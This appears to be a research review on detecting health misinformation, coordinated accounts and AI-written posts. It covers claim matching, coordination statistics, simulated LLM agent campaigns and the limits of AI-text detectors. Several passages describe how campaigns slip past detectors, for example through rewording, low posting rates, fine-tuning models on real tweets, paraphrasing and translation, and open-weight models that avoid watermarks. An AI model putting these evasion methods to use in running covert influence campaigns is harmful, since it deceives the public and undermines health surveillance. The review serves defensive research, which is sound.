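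BERTopic leaves some texts outside every topic, and Shen and colleagues assigned these to the nearest one. This makes the totals complete but could hide a new rumour, because the first 30 posts of a campaign may fit no existing topic. An analyst who wants an early warning should look at the unassigned texts before software adds them to existing topics.

Differences in language can also split one narrative into separate groups. Magomere and colleagues tested the embedding model used in *MMMMM* on claim matching, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 when they rewrote claims in Nigerian Pidgin. A rumour that circulates in both English and Pidgin could therefore form two groups that each look too small to matter.

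### Hard cases

New claims are a particular problem for matching. Even when someone has responded to a claim, there may be no settled verdict. On X, users can attach Community Notes to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. *Better with Experience* (2026) collected 48,295 English notes on health posts and found that only 13% had received a verdict. Raters had judged 4,874 notes helpful, so a matching system that used only those would have drawn on about one note in ten. However, claims tend to follow recurring patterns, so an old fact-check about one vaccine and infertility can help with a similar rumour about another vaccine.

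True facts can also mislead because of how they are arranged, as in the earlier example of the vaccinated hospital patients, so a fact-checker can verify every word of a post and still miss that it is misleading. *D-SECURE* (2026) cites earlier research in which classifiers recognised simple AI-written falsehoods but had trouble with texts that interleaved different kinds of content. Accurate advice can mislead too. Health content creators told researchers that overly general messages can do as much damage as outright misinformation, according to *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). For example, "Eat more bananas" is fine for most people but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease, who may need to limit potassium.

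Satire repeats a false claim to mock it. Zhou and colleagues' largest model scored 38.5% at recognising sarcasm or satire about COVID-19, while a larger general-purpose model, Mistral Large, reached 62%. Human labels are also unreliable here. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* describes a study of 1,000 tweets about vaccination, in which LLMs identified people's attitudes better than crowd workers did. Every method did worse on tweets where experts only partly agreed, often because of sarcasm or missing context.

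Personal testimony may be completely true. Suppose 100,000 women had the HPV vaccine as girls, and one in ten would have trouble conceiving whether or not they had been vaccinated. Ten thousand women could then truthfully write that they had the jab and later struggled to have a baby. Only the suggestion that one caused the other is false, and the cousin in the testimony above never states it. A classifier that flags such posts will flag many women who are describing their own lives, but ignoring these posts gives an operator an easy way to spread the rumour.

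Scientific advice changes, so labels can become outdated. One claim in Shen and colleagues' collection is that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does not recommend wearing masks, which was its advice to healthy people until April 2020. A classifier trained to treat this claim as false could flag an accurate account of the CDC's early position. Fact-checks and training labels therefore need dates, and a system should compare each post with the advice that applied when it was written.

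Many languages have few fact-checks and few labelled posts. Zhou and colleagues' largest model scored 41.8% at finding fake information in one collection of Arabic tweets, and Shen and colleagues' classifier works only in English. Nan lists uneven performance across languages among the main limits of automated detection. A modern LLM may read a language well enough to translate its posts into English and match them to fact-checks, but local rumours may have no English fact-check, and translation can lose a joke or a euphemism. An agency would need local reviewers to measure how often these problems occur.

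### What the operator can and cannot hide

An LLM can reword the infertility rumour 2,000 times, but every version still has to make the same claim. If a classifier found 88% of those posts, the share of VaxGuard's blunt falsehoods that GPT-4o detected, it would find 1,760. That would be more than enough for a health agency to see that the rumour is spreading, whoever wrote the posts.

The same 1,760 posts could also come from 1,760 sincere people. Of the cancer posts that both models flagged in Pessianzadeh and colleagues' study, 32% questioned the claim, 29% accepted it and 20% did both. Nearly half both asked for information and shared it. The researchers warn that some posts may reflect patients' uncertainty or incomplete understanding rather than an attempt to deceive.

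A cluster is no better evidence of a campaign. One operator might spread the infertility rumour, a story about drug company profits and a false list of side effects, and the software would put them in three groups. Each group would also contain posts from people who had heard the story elsewhere. Recognising the claim can still save an analyst a lot of work by reducing millions of posts to a few thousand worth examining. The analyst then has to look at the accounts that posted them to find out whether some share an operator.

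## How coordinated accounts are found, and what changes when an LLM writes the posts

Coordination analysis looks for groups of accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain, whether or not their claims are true. Each account can look ordinary on its own. For example, a single username change is unremarkable, but *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui et al., 2020) describes six Twitter accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves. Some of the names were pro-Trump and others anti-Trump, and the accounts seemed to be trying to raise money from both sides.

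Researchers developed most of these methods before LLMs were widely used. Many of the methods compare wording, which an LLM can easily vary.

### From a shared behaviour to a suspicious group

Pacheco and colleagues describe a general method that works with almost any kind of behaviour. Suppose an analyst suspects that some accounts are working together to promote websites that sell a "vaccine detox". The analyst would:

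1. Choose a behaviour that the accounts would probably share, such as posting the same links.
2. Drop accounts that have posted very few links, because two such accounts can easily match by accident.
3. List which links each account has posted, and how often.
4. Score every pair of accounts by how similar their lists are, giving more weight to rare links than to popular ones.
5. Keep only the strongest ties. In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% or 1%.
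6. Treat accounts that are still connected as a group, and read their posts.

The five case studies compared usernames, images, sequences of hashtags, retweets and posting times. In the hashtag study, Pacheco and colleagues expected that an operator might use a language model such as GPT-2 to paraphrase posts, but thought the paraphrases would probably keep the same hashtags. They therefore linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they found 1,809 such accounts.

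The largest group on one of those days had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president tweets calling for stricter gun control. Like the smokers who used Philip Morris's tool, the account holders may well have agreed with the text the software posted for them. The method correctly found coordination, but Pacheco and colleagues stress that it can't identify intent or show whether accounts are authentic.

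Bot detection is a poor substitute for looking for coordination. In two of the three case studies where researchers could check, a bot detector gave most of the coordinated accounts scores typical of humans.

### Correcting for busy accounts

Accounts that post a lot will match each other often, so an analyst has to correct for activity. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, use a simple formula:

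w = c ÷ √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matched posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the two accounts' total posts. If two newsrooms publish 1,000 posts each and 60 of them match, their weight is 60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06. Two campaign accounts with 50 posts each and 28 matches have a weight of 28 ÷ 50 = 0.56. Raw counts would rank the newsrooms first, and in the first tests for *TeleTwin* they did rank large news channels above the campaign's channels.

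The formula still gives busy accounts some advantage. The two newsrooms have a million possible pairs of posts (1,000 × 1,000), while the two campaign accounts have only 2,500. If six in every 100,000 pairs matched by chance, the newsrooms would have 60 matches and a weight of 0.06, and the campaign accounts would have 0.15 matches and a weight of 0.003. Chance could therefore explain all of the newsrooms' matches but not the campaign accounts' 28.

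Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, estimate how similar accounts would look by chance. They randomly reassign all the hashtags, links or retweets in a dataset among the accounts, keeping each account as active and each item about as popular as before. They repeat this 100,000 times to see how often two accounts as active as a real pair would look as similar as that pair does.

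Similarity scores depended heavily on how active the accounts were. On a scale from 0 to 1, two random accounts typically scored about 0.2 if each had used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 if each had used 500. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both scored about 0.74. The less active pair would score that high by chance less than 1% of the time, but the busier pair would do so more than 90% of the time.

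Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine state-backed operations on Twitter, using the platform's own labels. The best version's AUC averaged about 0.75 but ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method ranked ordinary accounts above the operation's accounts more often than not. The scores cover only the 4,937 of 9,822 operation accounts with enough activity to compare, so even a perfect ranking would have missed about half of them.

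### How small a campaign can be

What counts as chance depends partly on the baseline the analyst chooses. Suppose a health ministry announces a measles outbreak at 9:00, and two nurses share the link at 9:04 and 9:06. The timing may look suspicious compared with the nurses' usual posting hours, but it will seem normal compared with when everyone shared that link, because most people shared it that morning.

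Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four such definitions of chance on 26 labelled operations and seven kinds of behaviour. For most behaviours, whether an operation should be detectable at all depended on the definition used. They also found that a search for tightly connected groups almost always returns a statistically significant one, even when the search has missed the operation. An analyst therefore can't assume that such a group is the operation.

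Their theory also gives a minimum signal that any test needs. For a small group of k accounts among n, it is roughly:

μ = √(2 × ln(n ÷ k) ÷ (k − 1))

For each pair of accounts in the group, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as closely together. The signal μ is the average of −ln(p) over these pairs, minus 1, so it is zero when the accounts are independent.

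Detecting a campaign of 100 accounts among 10,000 requires a signal of at least about 0.31, and detecting a campaign of ten requires about 1.24. At these minimums, the geometric mean of the p-values for pairs of campaign accounts is about 0.27 in the larger campaign and 0.11 in the smaller one, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs. A large campaign can therefore be detectable even when no pair of its accounts looks particularly odd. Below the minimum signal, the false alarm rate and miss rate of any test add up to at least 34%. Practical algorithms often need a stronger signal than the minimum, because checking every possible group would take far too long.

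Combining several kinds of behaviour lowers the minimum, and four independent behaviours with equally strong signals halve it. This could help detect LLM-written campaigns, because analysts who can no longer use the wording as evidence may still have links, reposts and timing. In practice, though, these behaviours are rarely independent.

### What researchers found in health debates

The best-known version of the method looks for accounts that share the same links at almost the same time. *It takes a village to manipulate the media*, Fabio Giglietto and colleagues' study of the 2018 and 2019 Italian elections, found networks of Facebook pages and groups that did this repeatedly. Unconnected accounts may share the same popular article, but they are unlikely to repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other.

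*How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread* (Gruzd, Mai and Soares, 2022) applied the method to posts about a false COVID-19 cure. In July 2020, the doctor Stella Immanuel claimed at a press conference in Washington that hydroxychloroquine cured the disease. The researchers collected 7,737 public Facebook posts that mentioned Immanuel over three days and analysed them with CooRnet, a program from Giglietto's group.

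CooRnet calculates its threshold for suspicious speed from the sharing data. It took the 10% of links reshared most quickly and measured how long each took to reach half of its total shares, which gave a median of 71 seconds. It then connected pages and groups that had posted the same link within 71 seconds of each other. The resulting network had 1,390 pages and groups and 64,252 ties, so each was connected to about 92 others on average.

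To identify these clusters, the researchers read the groups' posts and links and checked which groups still existed 18 months later. Some clusters were made up of pro-Trump, QAnon or anti-vaccine groups that supported the drug. Others were made up of anti-Trump groups, which mostly shared news reports about the doctor's claims and the danger of health misinformation. About 23% of the right-leaning groups and 21% of the left-leaning ones had disappeared, compared with 17% of the whole network. Facebook may have removed some of them, but their owners may also have closed them.

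Gruzd and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm explicit coordination. Partisans who follow the same sources can share a link within seconds of each other without planning it. CrowdTangle's data also did not identify the members who posted in groups, so one enthusiast who pasted a link into 40 groups would have looked like 40 coordinated groups. Because CooRnet derives its threshold from the links that were shared fastest in the dataset, it would have produced a threshold even if nobody had coordinated.

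Supporters of vaccination also share links in coordinated networks. *The spread of pro- and anti-vaccine views by coordinated communities on facebook* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 3.5 million public posts. Anti-vaccine pages and groups formed denser link-sharing networks than pro-vaccine ones in the UK, but pro-vaccine networks were denser in the United States. A health agency that treated dense link sharing as a sign of manipulation would have seen more apparent manipulation among supporters of vaccination than among opponents in the United States.

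A case from Italy looks more like central control. *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts* (Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues, 2021), a study of COVID-19 misinformation, describes 26 Facebook pages that shared links in coordination and had almost 6 million subscribers in total. Together they published more than 18,000 posts a month, or about 23 per page per day, a rate that 26 unconnected volunteers seem unlikely to sustain.

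Other researchers looked for accounts whose posts tend to follow each other in time. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) inferred groups from accounts' activity, without using the text of their posts. In COVID-19 data it found groups whose main message was that the pandemic was a hoax. *VigDet* (2021) flagged about a quarter of the Twitter accounts (8,000 of 31,000) in a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The flagged accounts favoured anti-vaccine, anti-mask and anti-lockdown hashtags.

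Neither group of researchers had labels showing which COVID-19 accounts really belonged to a campaign, so they relied on what the accounts posted. This is weak confirmation because people who oppose vaccines follow one another and react to one another's posts, and a timing method could group them together even if nobody organised them.

*COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021) examined a sample of accounts and compared bot scores. It found two accounts that had posted identical content and reshared each other's posts. This is good evidence that the pair coordinated, but weaker evidence about the rest of the group, whose tweets contained only 5% more misinformation than the whole collection.

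### Adding evidence about who runs the accounts

In *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods*, Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025) propose asking four separate questions about a suspected campaign: whether the accounts are coordinated, whether they are authentic, what is known about the source, and how much impact the campaign has. They combine the answers into a likelihood score. Three well-documented campaigns, including a Russian operation on TikTok, scored between 32% and 64%, which suggests that outsiders can rarely answer all four questions with confidence.

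The same project, vera.ai, built a newer detection tool called CooRTweet, which can compare links, text, images and audio. It found 92% of the known coordinated accounts in a South Korean dataset. This figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many innocent accounts the tool would flag.

The project also ran the closest thing to an infodemic surveillance system that checks for coordination. From October 2023 it monitored 1,225 accounts with a record of problematic posts and looked for other accounts that shared the same links at the same time. By August 2024 it had found 2,126 more accounts and 10,681 coordinated links. The monitoring stopped when Meta closed CrowdTangle.

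The researchers later studied a network spreading false claims about Pope Francis's health. They looked up one of its most connected accounts on Facebook, and a detection tool judged the profile photo to be AI-generated. A fake photo suggests that the account holder is hiding something, and the hydroxychloroquine study lacked this kind of evidence.

Methods for detecting coordinated link sharing have also become more sophisticated. IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, warns in *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) that methods based on timing are easy to evade. Its own method, which it applied to 11.2 million posts from 16,169 pages, looks for unusually regular patterns in how fast and how often pages share links.

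Even a well-confirmed network of coordinated accounts may not count as "inauthentic". Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, point out that evidence of timed link sharing doesn't settle when coordination becomes inauthentic, and that Meta has narrowed its definition over the years. Some activity that Meta would once have removed can now stay on Facebook.

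### Fictional campaigns hidden in real Telegram data

Nobody outside a real campaign knows all its members, so researchers can't easily measure how many of them a detector misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis solved this by writing their own campaigns and adding them to a copy of real data. Their study was about war rather than health.

The real data were 1,074,018 English and Russian messages posted between March and August 2025 in 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Iran-Israel conflicts. A Telegram channel broadcasts to its subscribers, so it works more like a small news outlet than a personal account.

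Each fictional campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and an LLM wrote their posts. Every channel imitated the style of a real one and had ten ordinary news posts a day. In most tests it also had four posts a day pushing the campaign's claim. Some claims concerned invented organisations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were vague, such as a rumour that a humanitarian corridor would soon open. The researchers never posted any of this on Telegram.

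They compared five detectors:

- **Identical text:** two channels post the same text within an hour.
- **Shared links:** two channels post the same link within an hour.
- **Timing:** two channels post in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict.
- **Lexical similarity:** two channels publish posts within six hours of each other that use many of the same words and word pairs.
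- **Semantic similarity:** two channels publish posts within six hours of each other whose embeddings are very close (a cosine similarity of at least 0.85). The embedding model covers English and Russian, so it can match a post with its translation.

For the detectors that match posts, the researchers calculated the weight w for each pair of channels and scored each channel by adding its five highest weights.

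The researchers tested 20 kinds of campaign and generated each one three times. The table shows the average AUC for eight of these kinds, each with ten channels. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each channel made four campaign posts a day.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Lexical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
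| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Half English and half Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
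| In each channel's own voice, over six hours, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors worked only when the campaign left the trace it detects. Some AUCs are below 0.5, probably because real channels sometimes copy each other's text, so a campaign whose channels never repeat a sentence can look less coordinated than the real ones.

Lexical similarity was less affected by rewording, because posts about the same invented organisation must still include its name. It did worse on vague claims and on small campaigns, with an AUC of 0.63 for a reworded campaign of five channels.

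Semantic similarity detected every campaign that posted four times a day, with an AUC of 1.00. Rewording, translation, a smaller campaign and the heavy news traffic of the Iran–Israel war made almost no difference. When an analyst reviewed as many top-ranked channels as the campaign had members, at least 87% of those channels belonged to the campaign.

### Why the quiet campaigns disappeared

At one campaign post a day, semantic similarity had an AUC of 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 for posts in each channel's own voice. Despite these high AUCs, the ten top-ranked channels included on average only one from the campaign with reworded posts and about 0.3 from the campaign with posts in each channel's own voice.

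A method can have a high AUC and still put real channels at the top of its list, because real channels greatly outnumber the campaign's. With an AUC of 0.94, about 12 of the 195 real channels (6%) rank above the average campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten. With an AUC of 0.87, about 25 do.

The weight formula helps explain why this happened. A channel that makes four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day can match each of its partners on 4 of its 14 posts, a weight of 0.29. Its score, the sum of its five strongest ties, is then about 1.4. With one campaign post a day, the weight is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09, and the score is about 0.45. These figures assume that every campaign post matches its counterpart and nothing else matches. Among the real channels in a sample week, the median score was 0.14, and one in ten scored above 0.44. The quieter campaign therefore scored about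 as high as the top tenth of ordinary channels.

In the hardest case, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels (about 32) to catch 80% of the campaign's channels. A later section covers what such error rates mean for an agency's workload.

These mistakes were spread unevenly across the types of channel. The detector flagged 30% of the channels that promote alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of the pro-Russian channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The lexical detector made different mistakes. During the Iran–Israel war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

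Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the channels most at risk of being wrongly flagged as coordinated are those that relay the same news agencies or echo the same official line. They could measure this because they had labelled each channel's perspective beforehand. An agency that tracked only its overall error rate would miss that its mistakes fell mostly on one community.

The test has limits. The two quiet campaigns also used vague claims, so it is unclear how well the detector would find a quiet campaign with a distinctive claim. The fictional channels were new, but a real operator might use accounts with a long history. A single LLM wrote all the campaigns, and in some of them it failed to reword 3–6% of the posts, which left exact duplicates.

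### When ordinary posts also come from an LLM

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then replaced most of the real background posts with simulated ones. An LLM wrote the posts for 100 of the Telegram channels, imitating each channel's real posts, while 20 official and state media channels kept their real messages. The researchers added campaigns to this mixture and ran the same detectors.

All of the methods failed. Semantic similarity had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in the real data, but here its AUC was 0.57 to 0.61. Catching 80% of the campaign's channels with it also meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

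The main reason was that the simulated channels resembled each other. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. At 6.1, a channel's five strongest ties average more than 1, which is possible because one post can match several posts from another channel. The background channels therefore looked like one large campaign. The campaign's posts were also more diluted, because its channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten.

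The simulation probably exaggerates how similar real people's LLM-written posts would be. One model wrote the posts for every channel, and 52% of them concerned the conflict, compared with 27% of the real ones. A classifier could tell the simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. Thousands of people using different chatbots to express their own opinions should produce more variety. Still, if more people have chatbots write their posts, ordinary discussion could become more uniform, and coordinated posts would stand out less to semantic detectors.

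In some runs of the simulation, ordinary channels could also see the campaign's posts, and 10 to 15 of them per run published their own versions of its claim. The detector wrongly flagged some of these channels. In a health campaign, the equivalent would be a worried father who believes a false claim about a vaccine and repeats it in his own words, so that his posts resemble the operator's even though he is a victim of the campaign.

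### LLM agents that coordinate by themselves

In the Telegram test, the researchers planned what each campaign channel would post and when. An operator could instead give a group of LLM agents a goal and let them work out the rest.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 50 agents on a social network similar to Twitter. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. The researchers compared three versions. In the first, the ten agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they regularly discussed their results and received a shared list of strategies based on their suggestions.

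The agents received no human instructions along the way, and they coordinated more when they had more information about each other. They reshared the same posts more consistently, their messages became more alike, and their network became denser. Agents that were only told who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as agents that held group discussions.

There may be no written plan for investigators to find, only a prompt that states a goal. But the agents still left the traces that detectors look for, and these traces became stronger as the agents learned about each other. Orlando and colleagues measured coordination partly by comparing reshared posts and the similarity of texts, much as detectors do. But they did not test whether a detector could have picked out the ten agents, and a real operator's agents might behave differently.

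In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among 200 agents modelled on Reddit users, then added 80 agents that argued for the opposite of the majority's view. The effect depended heavily on the topic, with opposition to capitalism rising by 33 percentage points and opposition to feminism by only half a point. He, Shen and colleagues argue that each message can look normal while the influence appears only in the overall distribution of opinions.

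This seems to favour monitoring a population over judging single posts. But opinion can also shift because of a news story or a good argument, so a health agency would still need other evidence to connect a shift to a campaign. The simulated people were also LLMs, and the Telegram study suggests that LLM agents converge more readily than humans.

Real campaigns also vary in influence. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) examined how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 UK general election and found that coordinated accounts had limited influence. But some state-backed operations in other countries reached as many users in the researchers' model as the best-connected accounts would have. A health agency that finds a coordinated network therefore still has to find out how much influence it has before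 deciding whether to respond.

### From war coverage to health

The simpler detectors should have the same weaknesses on health topics. A tool that looks for identical text will miss differently worded posts whether they are about an aid convoy or a measles vaccine.

Semantic similarity is less certain to work as well in health, where many innocent groups post similar messages. Suppose twelve volunteers for an endometriosis charity each post 40 times a month, and 14 of each volunteer's posts make the same points about waiting times for surgery. Each pair has a weight of 14 ÷ 40 = 0.35. A volunteer's five strongest ties then add up to 1.75, which is higher than the 1.4 calculated for the louder Telegram campaigns. Local radio stations that summarise the same ministry bulletins and clinics that repost the same vaccination reminders would also score highly.

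Many accounts in health discussions also post only occasionally. The Telegram channels published dozens of posts over two weeks, which gave the detectors plenty to compare. If an operator posted twice from each of 300 accounts, a detector would have only two posts per account to compare. Silva and colleagues' method would exclude all 300 because it requires at least ten posts per account.

Comparing accounts in pairs also produces more false matches as the number of accounts grows. The 195 real Telegram channels form 18,915 pairs, while 100,000 people discussing a vaccine form about 5 billion. If one pair in a million looked suspicious by chance, the Telegram data would probably contain no such pair, and the vaccine discussion would contain about 5,000.

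*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2024) studied X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election and found that coordination often crossed platforms. EARS could not have used any of these methods on its published results, which contained no account names.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking beyond the similarity of posts to each account's history, its changing position in the network and who influences whom. This would help an analyst tell that the endometriosis charity's volunteers are real people, since they probably joined at different times and have posted about other parts of their lives for years. The analyst could also phone the charity. A fake patient's account might have a convincing history too, but the platform may hold login records that show who controls it.

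The test suggested earlier for EARS, which adds LLM-written posts to a stored collection, would also suit these detectors. Researchers would need to label the patient groups, clinics and news relays beforehand to report how often the detector wrongly flags each of them.

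## AI-text detectors, on single posts and across a population

AI-text detectors, which estimate whether an AI system wrote a text, could help when coordination analysis is inconclusive. Twelve accounts that make the same points about surgery waiting times may belong to twelve charity volunteers or to one operator. Evidence that an LLM wrote all their posts would make a single operator more likely, though volunteers use chatbots too. The Dutch journalists who investigated the EU tobacco comments relied partly on a detector, but they had whole comments to examine, whereas health posts are often only a sentence or two.

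### Three kinds of detector

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and AI text. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had several LLMs write 505,159 posts for X on 11 controversial topics, including COVID-19. GPT-4o's posts were longer than human ones, contained far more emojis and mentioned other users less often. A classifier can learn such differences without anyone listing them, but it may miss text from a model whose output was not in its training data.

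A statistical test measures how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text and calculates how probable each word was, given the words before it. LLMs tend to choose probable words, so their text usually has a low "perplexity", an average measure of surprise:

perplexity = [1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

If a language model gives four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is about 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.02, it is about 14, which looks more human. Binoculars, a widely used test, divides perplexity by a measure of how improbable one language model's predictions for the same text are under another model. Without that step, an unusual topic could make AI text look human.

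A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses each word to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, and the model favours the green ones when it picks the next word. Anyone who knows how the software makes the split can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a human writer will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. Fewer than one in ten million such texts would contain 140 by chance. But an operator can avoid the watermark by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on their own computer.

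### Why short, edited and translated posts are hard

Short posts contain too little evidence to reliably distinguish watermarked text from human writing. A watermarked post of 20 words might have 14 green words, the same 70% as in the longer text, but about 6% of human posts of that length would have at least 14 by chance.

Classifiers also do worse on short posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected 73,521 messages from Reddit and public Telegram chats in 17 languages and had two open-weight LLMs imitate the people who wrote them. The average human message was 156 characters long. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on messages longer than 150.

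Text that a person has edited after an AI wrote it carries traces of both. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors do poorly when passages are short, when human and AI sentences alternate, or when people edit the AI's sentences. Results depend heavily on the detector, though. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on 258 English texts that people had written together with an LLM. An open-weight version of Pangram, the detector the Dutch journalists used, flagged 94%, while Binoculars flagged 34%.

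An operator can also edit text to escape detection. The statistical test in *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling it. The test missed 32% of AI texts after words were swapped for synonyms and 19% after the texts were paraphrased.

When a message is translated, its content and its wording can come from different authors. If a Filipino mother writes about her son's fever in Tagalog and has a chatbot translate it into English, a detector may correctly find AI wording in a post whose content is entirely hers. Conversely, an operator could have an LLM write a rumour in English and pay a person to translate it into Tagalog, in which case a detector run on the Tagalog would be analysing a human's wording.

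### How well detectors do on social media

In Dawkins and colleagues' study, a classifier detected posts from standard LLMs with up to 99% accuracy under ideal conditions, when it had been trained on posts from the same models. The researchers then fine-tuned the LLMs, or trained them further, on 800 or 2,000 real tweets. GPT-4o's excess emojis and extra length almost disappeared, and detection became much less accurate, especially when the detectors had no access to the fine-tuned model, as is normal for a health agency. Human readers correctly judged only 54% of posts from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Fine-tuning a model cost between 3 cents and $26.

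Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their detectors on their own imitated posts and on Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter bots from 2023. The figures are AUCs.

| Detector | Imitated posts | Posts by real bots | Real bot accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical test | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars, a statistical test | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on an older collection of social media posts | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
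| Classifier trained on the imitated posts (mBERT) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The older collection is *MultiSocial* (2024), in which LLMs mostly paraphrased existing posts. The classifier trained on it had an AUC of 0.97 on other MultiSocial posts but 0.58 on real bots, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures from a detector's own benchmark.

An analyst can roughly convert an AUC into error rates if the scores of human and AI posts both follow bell curves of the same width. At an AUC of 0.72, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human posts would catch about 21% of AI posts. At 0.97, it would catch about 84%.

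Today's bots are probably harder to detect than those in Fox8-23. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the Fox8-23 bots were found because their posts revealed that they were bots, and that AI writing has improved since then. In their test, posts were harder to detect when they came from the larger of the two LLMs, or when the LLM had seen examples of the user's earlier conversations.

### Languages and non-native writers

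The same study reports results for each language. The table shows AUCs on imitated posts for six of the 17.

| Language | Fast-DetectGPT | Classifier trained on the imitated posts (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Japanese | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The classifier did well in every language except Chinese, but the 17 languages don't include Swahili or Tagalog, the language of many posts in the Sinovac campaign. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers from 2019 to 2024, also found a critical gap in detection across languages.

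Statistical tests can fail outside English. In *LLMTrace* (2025), Binoculars classified 60% of English texts correctly but only 41% of Russian ones, and it missed almost all of the Russian AI text. A trained classifier was right about 98% of the time in both languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* reports that most competing statistical tests also performed much worse on news text in other languages, especially those with non-Latin scripts. On the social media posts, however, Fast-DetectGPT did better in Russian than in English, possibly because Trokhymovych and colleagues had replaced its underlying language models with multilingual ones.

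Detectors can make different kinds of errors in different languages. *Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that the most common error in Hindi was flagging formal or template-like human text as AI, while in Arabic and Russian it was missing AI text that resembled the human examples. A health agency using such detectors would tend to wrongly flag posts by Hindi speakers and miss AI-generated campaigns in Arabic and Russian.

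Non-native writers of English face a similar problem. A 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language use more common words, which lowers the perplexity. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary.

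Detectors have changed since 2023. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, as saying that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. Nearly every social media post is shorter than that, so the difference could still affect them. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic texts before and after professional English editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors. A migrant nurse's risk of being wrongly flagged may therefore depend on which detector an agency uses.

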